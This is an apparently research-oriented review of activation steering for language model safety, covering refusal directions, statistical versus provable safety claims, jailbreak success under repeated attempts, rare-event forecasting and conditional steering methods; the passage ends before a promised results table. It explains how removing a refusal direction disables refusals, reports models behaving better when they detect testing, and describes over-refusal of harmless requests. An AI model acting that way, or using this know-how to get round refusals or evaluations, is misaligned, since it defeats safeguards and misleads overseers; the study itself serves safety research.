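# Statistical and provable safety in activation-steered language models

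## Activation steering and two kinds of safety claim

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers use it to strengthen a model's refusal of dangerous requests, or to turn refusal off and study how the model behaves without it. Steering takes little compute, and the simplest version only adds one vector to the activations.

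The evidence that steering makes a model safer is nearly always that it gave fewer harmful answers on a set of test prompts. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, accordingly lists the target of steering as the "average case". Some other prompt, perhaps one that an attacker has searched for, may still produce a harmful answer. Only a proof that covers every prompt in a stated set can rule this out for that set, and such a proof is much harder to get.

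### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network called an MLP processes each token's vector on its own. Both add their outputs to the vector, so a token's vector at layer 20 is its starting value plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

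Because the residual stream is a sum, whoever runs the model can add another term to it, which the later layers will then process. Ordinary parts of the network do something similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a single MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, and they interpret a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. Artificial steering differs in that someone with access to the model's internals controls the extra term. A person typing into a chat window does not have that access.

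### Finding a direction and editing along it

The usual recipe for a steering vector is difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model they studied on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has read the whole request and has not yet begun its reply. For a given layer and token position, let a be the average activation over the harmful instructions and b the average over the harmless ones. The steering vector is

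r = a − b

The vector points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each type and kept the one that best met three criteria: removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and the model's other behaviour changed little.

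The method has barely changed since. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), from November, applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) also contrast refused prompts with answered ones in *AlphaSteer*. This contrast mostly agrees with the original one on plain requests, but the two differ on harmful prompts that the model answers, which are the cases a safeguard has to handle.

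An average can also pick up unintended patterns. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) extracted vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, and measured how far each vector moved two models toward the intended answer on each input. In several sets, the vector moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half the inputs. This was partly because some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels during extraction.

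There are three basic ways to edit an activation h with a vector r. Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, and r̂·h is the projection of h onto r̂, a number that measures how far h extends in that direction. The table applies each edit to two toy two-component activations, with r̂ = (1, 0).

| Edit | Formula | (5, 2) becomes | (1, 2) becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a vector (here λr = 2r̂) | h′ = h + λr | (7, 2) | (3, 2) |
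| Remove the direction | h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂ | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Limit the projection to a ceiling c (here 3) | h′ = h − max(0, r̂·h − c)r̂ | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, and λ sets the size of the shift. Removal sets every projection onto the steering direction to zero. Arditi and colleagues add the direction at only one layer but remove it at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write it back in. A ceiling lowers only the projections above a maximum to that maximum, and a floor raises only those below a minimum to that minimum.

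However, zero is not necessarily a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that removal erases whatever a linear readout could recover about the concept, but does not guarantee that the rest of the network can use the resulting vector. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, removal produced nonsense text.

### The refusal direction

Safety researchers have steered refusal more than any other behaviour. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unedited, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing one direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the same direction while they answered 100 harmless instructions made them start refusing those too. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could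 be dangerous.

That direction is called the refusal direction, though the name slightly overstates how uniform refusal is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal and finds that their directions differ geometrically, and that steering along them changes the style of the refusal more than its frequency. But removing a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal broadly across the categories, so the directions share a large component despite their differences.

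The yoga answer is an example of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is a persistent problem with fixed vectors. Sheng and colleagues describe a user who asks who created the Superman cartoon character and gets a refusal, because the edit pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt. Much recent work therefore makes the edit depend on the input.

The opposite failure usually involves an adversarial prompt, an input chosen to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One kind is a jailbreak, in which the user rephrases a prohibited request or embeds it in other text so that the model answers it. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will later read. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited behaviour according to a stated judge,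 usually another model.

That number depends on both the judge and the text around the prompt. Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by building it into the weights, then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with the benchmark's own classifier as judge. With the same edit, requests and judge, the attack success rate for Llama-2 7B was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rate was 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it.

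### Where steering is in use in 2026

Steering is still mostly a research subject as a defence. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), one of the more developed examples, subtracts a vector from the activations of all text that an agent's tools return, to make the agent less likely to follow instructions hidden there. Across five open-weight models, the success rate of held-out injection attacks ranged from 0.21 to 1.00 without steering and from 0.00 to 0.17 with it.

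Auditing is the more established use of steering inside laboratories. It measures a model's behaviour but does not directly protect anyone. A model that internally represents being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors suppress that representation and test again. Anthropic discusses this technique in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which also includes an experiment that steers Mythos 5 against its internal representation of being graded. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but that its rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8% under one such steering vector.

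In June 2026, steering nearly became a standing safeguard in a major product. According to the first version of the Fable 5 card, which Willison (2026) quoted the day after release, Anthropic would covertly make the model less effective at frontier AI development through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The wording does not specify which of these methods actually ran. Researchers objected, and within two days of the card's release Anthropic had replaced this safeguard, which it now describes as a runtime modification of the model's capabilities, with classifiers that detect requests about frontier AI development and pass them to a less capable model.

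Since then, companies have described only other kinds of safeguards. In September, Anthropic again described classifiers that block exchanges, in this case for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August survey of frontier developers, covers five practices: data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release.

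### Two claims about a steered model

Let M be a steered model and M(x) its reply to the prompt x. A statistical claim has the form

Pr[M(x) is harmful] ≤ ε, when x is drawn from D

where D is a distribution of prompts and ε is a small number. Testers never observe this probability itself. They estimate it from a sample, with a confidence bound that narrows as the sample grows. A provable claim has the form

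φ(M, x) holds for every x in X, given the assumptions A

where X is a set of prompts and φ is a property that M either has or lacks on each of them.

The statistical claim limits the probability that D assigns to F, the set of all prompts on which the model fails. If φ means "does not fail", the provable claim is that no prompt in X is in F. An attacker does not draw prompts from D and needs only one prompt in F, so the probability of F matters to an attacker only as far as it affects how hard the search is. If the provable claim is true and D never produces a prompt outside X, the statistical claim follows with ε = 0. Inferring the provable claim from the statistical one would require an ε smaller than the probability of the rarest prompt in X. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than any sample could contain.

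Suppose a tester samples 10,000 requests for malware, worded as ordinary users would word them, and a steered model refuses 9,997. The statistical claim that the model refuses such requests, with ε = 0.1%, is then well supported. The provable claim over the same pool of requests is false, because the model failed to refuse three of them. Anyone who finds one of those three can resend it as often as they like, and if the model always picks its most probable next token, it will fail every time.

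To prove the claim instead, someone would have to replace the word "requests" with a set X. Nobody can write down the set of all requests for malware, since whether a text is one can depend on what its sender wants. A list of 1,000 specific requests is a definite X, and running the model on each of them would check the claim for that list, but an attacker will write a request that isn't on it. The set of all texts up to a certain length is also definite and includes every malware request within that length. But it includes the harmless requests too, so the difficulty of saying what counts as malware moves from X into φ. The same issue arises with sets of activations. Sheng and colleagues construct their edit so that, in the equations, it is exactly zero on a sample of activations from benign prompts. The equations don't guarantee this for a benign prompt whose activation is not a combination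 of the sampled ones, so the evidence for such prompts is again statistical.

A proof about refusal requires defining "refuses" as a property φ that a checker can evaluate. One of the measures Arditi and colleagues used counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", though they acknowledge the limits of this shortcut. Under that φ, a model that apologises and then prints working malware satisfies the claim, so the proof could be sound and the harm still happen. A model that refuses everything also satisfies it, so a useful specification needs a second property for harmless requests. φ can also be defined on activations, for instance by requiring that the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 20 never drop below some floor. An edit can enforce that exactly, but the property is defined only on the activations, not on the reply.

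The assumptions A are easy to overlook because they are outside the formula's main clause. A proof about the malware filter might assume that the steering code runs on every token, that nobody has altered the weights, and that the computer's arithmetic is exact, which is not true on real hardware. A theorem by Mishra and colleagues illustrates each part of such a claim. They prove that steered activations almost surely do not match those of any real prompt. X is the set of all prompts that fit in the model's context window. The assumptions include that training began from randomly drawn weights and that the MLPs use a smooth function of a particular type, such as GELU. The theorem does not cover networks that use ReLU, which has a kink. Here φ is only the property that two vectors are not identical, so the theorem does not rule out a prompt whose activations are very close to the steered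 ones and lead to the same words.

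## What a measured reduction in harmful behaviour establishes

Safety tests of steering usually run a set of prompts with and without the edit and count the harmful replies. Suppose the unedited model fails on 10 of 100 prompts and the steered model on none. The steered model is almost certainly safer on prompts like these. But its failure rate on them could still be almost 3%, and the test sets no limit on its failure rate for other kinds of prompt.

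### What a clean test can rule out

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn from the test distribution D. If testers draw n prompts independently, the model passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 100, this gives p = 2.95%. For larger samples the bound is close to 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support a rate below 0.1%, and about three million to support a rate below one in a million. A tester who always computes the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of tests.

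A similar calculation covers tests with some failures. The three failures in 10,000 malware requests from the earlier example give an upper bound of about 0.08%, so they support a claim that the true rate is below 0.1%. When failures are few, the range of plausible true rates stays wide. Angell, Singhal and colleagues calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that an observed rate of 0.1% in 10,000 replies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.048% to 0.18%.

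The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If a model tends to pass or fail all wordings of a request together, a benchmark of ten requests, each worded ten ways, supports a much weaker bound than 100 separate requests would.

The bound also holds only for D. Suppose users send prompts from another distribution, D′, and no prompt is more than k times as likely under D′ as under D. The failure rate under D′ is then at most k times the rate under D. With k = 10, a bound of 3% becomes 30%, and with k = 34 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. If D′ includes prompts that D never produces, no finite k exists and this argument gives no bound.

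Ordinary rewording of a query can change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals, and estimated how likely each version was to draw a harmful reply. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

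### Errors by the judge

Testers rarely read every reply, so what they measure is how often a judge flags one. If the judge flags a share s of harmful replies and a share f of harmless ones, the flagged rate is

q = sp + f(1 − p)

If a judge flags none of the replies to 100 test prompts, the result puts an upper bound of 3% on q, the rate at which the judge flags replies, not on p, the true rate of harmful replies. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, the upper bound on p is 6%. To estimate s and f, the shares of harmful and harmless replies that the judge flags, testers need people to label a sample of replies. The sample should preferably come from the steered model, because steering may change the style of the replies and therefore the judge's error rates.

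Automatic judges vary a good deal in how well they agree with people. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared an automatic judge of steered replies with human raters. They found a macro-F1 of only 0.56, where 1 means the judge got every label right, and declined to draw firm conclusions from the judge's scores. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, had better results on the simpler question of whether a steered reply made sense and contained a requested feature. Their judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

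Automatic judges can also disagree with each other. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,000 times per request. The attack succeeded on 97.6% of the requests according to one judge and 88.0% according to another.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

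1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With N = 100, this is 63% for p = 1% and 95% for p = 2.95%, the rate that a clean test of 100 prompts cannot rule out.

An attacker can also choose which prompt to repeat, so the average failure rate over all prompts is not enough to work out the risk. The table compares two hypothetical models that each give harmful replies 1% of the time on average.

| Chance of at least one harmful reply | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% of prompts always fail |
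| --- | --- | --- |
| One reply to a random prompt | 1% | 1% |
| One reply to each of 100 random prompts | 63% | 63% |
| 100 replies to the same random prompt | 63% | 1% |
| One reply to the worst prompt | 1% | 100% |

A model that always fails on a few prompts can have the same average failure rate as one that occasionally fails on many. A test that samples one reply per prompt cannot distinguish the two, though the first is the better target for an attacker. Testers have to sample many replies to each prompt to see how the risk is distributed.

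Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 plainly worded harmful queries, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the queries. When it sampled its replies at random, as chat models normally do, 74% of the queries received at least one harmful reply in 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the least affected of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The sampled figures are very sensitive to errors by the judge that classifies the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of queries even if the model never gave a harmful one.

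Real models usually fall between the two models in the table. If every prompt carried the same risk, the share of prompts with no failures so far would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. If a few prompts always failed and the rest never did, that share would stop shrinking after the first attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a pattern that researchers reported in 2024, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, both for models solving mathematics problems and for jailbreaks.

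Feng and colleagues derive a closely related law from the spread of risk across prompts. They assume that the success probability of a single attempt varies from prompt to prompt according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant. The more prompts there are with a risk close to zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly the attack progresses. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts would leave about 40% of the unbroken prompts still unbroken.

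The law was tested on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate gave an error of 12 points. This method assigns zero risk to any request on which the first 100 attempts all failed, but later attempts succeed on many of those requests.

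Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. In experiments on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent grew slowly with the number of attempts, so a forecast that held it constant would eventually understate the risk. Biroli's alternative model, fitted to at most 100 random variations of each prompt, predicted success rates at 10,000 variations under two different judges. This model covers only attacks whose attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than it predicts.

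### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from one scale to the other. For each test query they measure an elicitation probability, the probability that a reply shows the behaviour. This can be tiny but still informative when every sampled reply is harmless. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest score among n queries grows roughly as

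ψ(n) ≈ c + d log n

They fit c and d to the ten scores and read off the line at a larger n.

The forecasts were checked against 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all tests of the riskiest single query, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

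The overall risk depends on more than the riskiest query. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this aggregate risk as well as the risk from the riskiest query. For both forecasts, they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers do not adapt to the model.

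Measuring small elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by using activation steering to make the model less safe. They sample replies from the steered model, where harmful ones are more common, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. A reply that steering has made 100 times as likely counts as a hundredth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

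Later work has estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, though only in small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead of its activations, and need no initial examples of the rare event. They tested events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of their estimates fell within a factor of roughly 16 of the true probability.

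A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would normally have more reason to fear an underestimate of that size than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked with models of one to four layers and found that some estimators return exactly zero for the rarest events because they never find an input that triggers them. A method that tends to overestimate did best when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, while a less biased method usually did best when the scoring penalised both errors about equally.

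### Uneven effects across inputs

A lower average failure rate can also hide prompts that steering has made worse. Suppose an unedited model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and its steered version fails on 20. Steering may have fixed 95 of the original failures and caused 15 new ones on prompts where the unedited model did not fail.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering sometimes moved behaviour in the wrong direction. In some of the datasets where this happened, the inputs formed two clusters, and steering had a negative effect on one of them, so the average effect described few individual inputs well. The steering vectors also worked less well on average when the system or user prompt differed from the one used to extract them.

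*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) investigates why steering is unreliable, using Llama-2 7B and 36 multiple-choice datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Changing the format of the training prompts made little difference. Each pair of contrasting training examples gives a difference vector, and steering was more reliable when these vectors pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that the model represents many behaviours non-linearly, so a single fixed direction is too simple for them.

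*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines individual failures. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failed prompts, the activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for those prompts. If so, a more carefully extracted vector would not help.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) instead trace much of the problem to a small part of the steering vector. They measured how abruptly three models' outputs respond to small changes of the vector in different directions. The part of the vector along the most sensitive directions made up 1% to 5% of its squared length. When they steered along this part alone, the models favoured the undesired token on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. On refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the figure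 was 100% at all three layers tested. These percentages also count inputs on which the model favoured the undesired token before steering, so they are not comparable with Braun and colleagues' one third. Subtracting the sensitive part gave better results than the standard vector in all 25 tests with longer generated text.

Luo and colleagues test a steering vector's average effect separately from its effect on the inputs it serves worst. On Qwen3-14B, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy raised the right answer's score relative to the wrong answer's by an average of 4.2, more than any of 320 random directions did. But on seven of the 128 inputs, it lowered the right answer's relative score by at least 1.5, and it failed the test for the worst-served inputs. Luo and colleagues had not established how readily that test detects a real benefit, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence of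 benefit.

Multiple-choice scores may not carry over to written answers. Fan and colleagues studied written answers directly, generating 1.4 million steered replies from three models with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The replies covered 150 concepts, mostly matters of style, format and persona. Averaged over all the steering strengths they tried, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. Weak steering left the concept out, strong steering made the reply incoherent, and the range that worked differed from concept to concept. A classifier using activations from the first few tokens of a reply predicted the outcome on concepts absent from its training data with a macro-F1 of about 0.7.

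### Uses of statistical evidence

Showing that one method is better than another takes far fewer prompts than showing that either is safe. In the opening example, steering changed the result on ten prompts, all for the better. If steering made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and all ten would be improvements in about one test in 1,000.

Such a comparison is valid for the number of attempts tested. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text of a request succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore includes a follow-up experiment that limits two attack methods to the same five candidate responses per request.

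Failure rates are also the right measure of ordinary risk, as long as the test prompts resemble real use. If a model receives a million malware requests a day, an upper bound of 0.08% means the developer should plan for up to 800 failures a day. Because usage changes, the developer has to keep sampling. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could show that a model is getting close to a harmful behaviour before it occurs.

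Tests are also good at finding failures, and confirming a failure doesn't require a confidence bound. A person can read the reply, confirm that it is harmful and add the prompt to later tests. Forecasts can help direct the search. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to decide which of two models should generate test queries on a fixed budget. They picked the better model in 63% of cases, and in 79% of the cases where the choice changed the highest elicitation probability more than a hundredfold.

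## How a steered model decides when and how hard to steer

Newer methods reduce the over-refusal that fixed vectors cause by computing the edit from the activation, so that a request for malware gets a strong push toward refusal and a harmless question gets little or none. Developers fit these methods to example prompts, and the designs differ in how they handle activations unlike those the examples produce.

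### Why a fixed vector causes over-refusal

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever the projection of its activation onto the refusal direction exceeds 5. A jailbreak prompt has a projection of 2 and a harmless question has a projection of 1. Adding 3.5 to both makes the model refuse the jailbreak and still answer the question. But if another jailbreak has a projection of 0.5, any amount added to every prompt that is large enough to make the model refuse this jailbreak also makes it refuse the harmless question.

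A fixed refusal vector can make a model refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested one on seven models with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Steering raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19% to 98% on the harmful prompts and from 1% to 92% on the harmless ones. Across the seven models, it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts to between 46% and 99%.

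Weaker steering reduces over-refusal, but it also reduces refusal of harmful prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured both rates at several strengths and found they rose together across the whole range. Directions related to safety and content policy reached their maximum effect at lower strengths than directions related to missing capabilities or underspecified requests.

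Another option is to subtract the part of the vector associated with false refusals. A method called Surgical does this, then applies the resulting vector to every prompt. When Sheng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered, such as how to kill a Python process, fell from 92% to 62%.

### Steering as a learned lookup

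Input-dependent steering replaces the fixed vector r with a function of the activation:

h′ = h + λs(h)

The function s takes an activation h and returns the vector to add to it. Developers fit s to activations from labelled prompts. The activation can determine whether to steer, in which direction and how strongly. Steering with a fixed vector r is the special case s(h) = r.

A learned lookup returns an answer for every possible activation, including those far from its training data, whereas an ordinary lookup table has no entry for items nobody added.

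Many lookups contain a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from an activation. Probes are useful because harmful and harmless prompts tend to produce activations in different regions. The methods below use this difference to choose how to edit the activation. Some other designs turn a probe's boundary into a hard constraint on the activation.

### Steering past a threshold

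The method that Lee and colleagues propose, conditional activation steering or CAST, switches a fixed vector on or off. It uses a behaviour vector v, which induces refusal, and a condition vector c, which helps to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. At one layer, CAST projects the activation h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection:

sim = |c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

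The similarity is 0 when h is perpendicular to c and 1 when h is parallel to it. The implementation applies tanh to the projection before the comparison. CAST adds v at a set of layers if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and otherwise adds nothing.

To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a benign instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. To find v, they attached refusing and complying openings to 100 ordinary instructions and applied the same procedure to the activations at those openings.

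A search over the first half of the model's layers then found the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated the training prompts. Hermes 2 Pro was steered if the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048, and Zephyr was steered if the similarity at layer 2 was above 0.558.

With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones. Across the seven models, refusals of harmless prompts fell to between 1.8% and 6.8%. Six of the models also refused fewer harmful prompts than they did with the fixed vector. The harmless test prompts were not used in training, but both sets came from Alpaca, so this was an easy test of over-refusal.

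CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the check triggers steering, steering continues for every token of the reply. Otherwise, steering stays off regardless of what the model writes later.

### Steering by degrees

A threshold treats an activation just past it the same as one far past it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gradual scale instead. Their method, DSAS, fits a probe at each steered layer and uses its output as a gate g between 0 and 1:

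g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

Here θ is a vector and b a number, both fitted to data. When the edit adds a vector, the steered activation is h + g(h)λr. An activation gets 95% of λr when θ·h + b is 3, 50% when it is 0 (the probe's boundary), and 5% when it is −3. The gate can also scale other kinds of edit, because it only interpolates between the original activation and the edited one.

The gate needs little data; Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. An activation has far more components than there are sentences, so a probe could separate the two groups perfectly by fitting noise. To reduce this risk, they compressed the activations to five components before fitting the probe.

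They also averaged the activations over each sentence, because nobody had labelled which tokens made a sentence toxic. When the model runs, the gate processes one token at a time, so it can change the steering strength during a reply, which CAST cannot do. However, the gate's probe was trained on sentence averages, not individual tokens.

The main tests measured toxic text, not refusal. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at settings that kept two measures of general ability close to the unsteered model's. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the toxicity score was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with a fixed vector, 9.8% with the same vector and a gate, and 11.1% with CAST.

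In a smaller demonstration, a model was steered away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with a fixed vector switched to writing about computer code. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the overall steering strength.

If the probe cannot separate the two groups, its output stays near 0.5, and DSAS applies a fixed vector at about half strength to every prompt instead of steering selectively. Developers can skip layers where the probe is inaccurate.

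### AlphaSteer

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, has no threshold or separate probe. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ to get the steering vector:

s = Δh

Sheng and colleagues replace the activation h with h + λΔh, where Δ is a matrix and λ sets the steering strength. They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

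**The benign constraint.** Let H_b be a matrix whose columns are activations from benign prompts. The requirement that none of these activations change is

ΔH_b = 0

This holds when every row of Δ is perpendicular to every benign activation. The vectors that are perpendicular to all the benign activations form what Sheng and colleagues call the null space of H_b. They find it from the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ, a matrix whose size depends on the length of an activation and not on the number of prompts. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the projection onto the null space is

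P = UUᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P removes its component in the span of the benign activations, so PH_b = 0. If Δ = WP, the benign constraint therefore holds for any matrix W.

**The regression.** W is then free to serve the second aim. Let H_m contain activations from harmful prompts, and let R be a matrix of the same size in which every column is r. Sheng and colleagues choose W to minimise

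‖WPH_m − R‖² + α‖WP‖²

The first term is the squared error in reproducing r for each harmful prompt. The second penalises large entries, to limit overfitting. This problem has an exact solution:

W = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. Fitting AlphaSteer to Llama-3.1-8B took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes to fine-tune the model to refuse using the same amount of data.

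Because every column of R is the same vector, the solution simplifies. Δ equals rwᵀ for some vector w, so

s = (w·h)r

AlphaSteer therefore always steers along the refusal direction. What it learns is w, which sets the amount.

**An example in three dimensions.** Suppose the benign activations span the first two axes, so that all of them have a third component of zero. The null space is then the third axis, and P keeps only the third component of an activation. Suppose also that the harmful training activations are all (1, 0, 1), which P turns into (0, 0, 1). Leaving out the penalty, the regression requires Δ to map this to r. The solution is

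Δ = re₃ᵀ

where e₃ = (0, 0, 1). The steering vector is r multiplied by the activation's third component.

| Activation h | Steering vector Δh |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 1) | r |
| (1, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.1r |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | −r |

The activation (1, 0.5, 0) gets no steering because it is a combination of benign activations, and it would get none even if it came from a harmful prompt. In the last row, the component that triggers steering is reversed. Because the method is linear, this reverses the push too, and the model moves away from refusal.

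**The null space in practice.** Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, mostly general instructions with some maths problems. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, so this many activations could easily span the whole space. Only Δ = 0, which never steers, would then satisfy the constraint exactly. They therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, so even the benign activations used for fitting can get a small push. In the example above, this is like ignoring a benign activation's third component of 0.01 during fitting. Steering then adds 0.01r to that activation.

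Treating 60% of the eigenvalues as zero is a compromise between safety and usefulness. When 10% were treated as zero, Llama-3.1-8B refused 82% of jailbreak prompts and averaged 67.4 on four tests of usefulness. When 99% were treated as zero, it refused 99% of jailbreak prompts, but its average fell to 42.1.

To compute r, Sheng and colleagues sorted 720 harmful prompts by whether the model refused them. They fitted the regression to 2,000 harmful prompts, including 1,000 jailbreaks. They read the activation at the last token of each prompt and fitted a separate Δ for each of several middle layers.

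The tests applied seven kinds of jailbreak, none of them in the training data, to 100 harmful questions. GPT-4o judged whether the model refused. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

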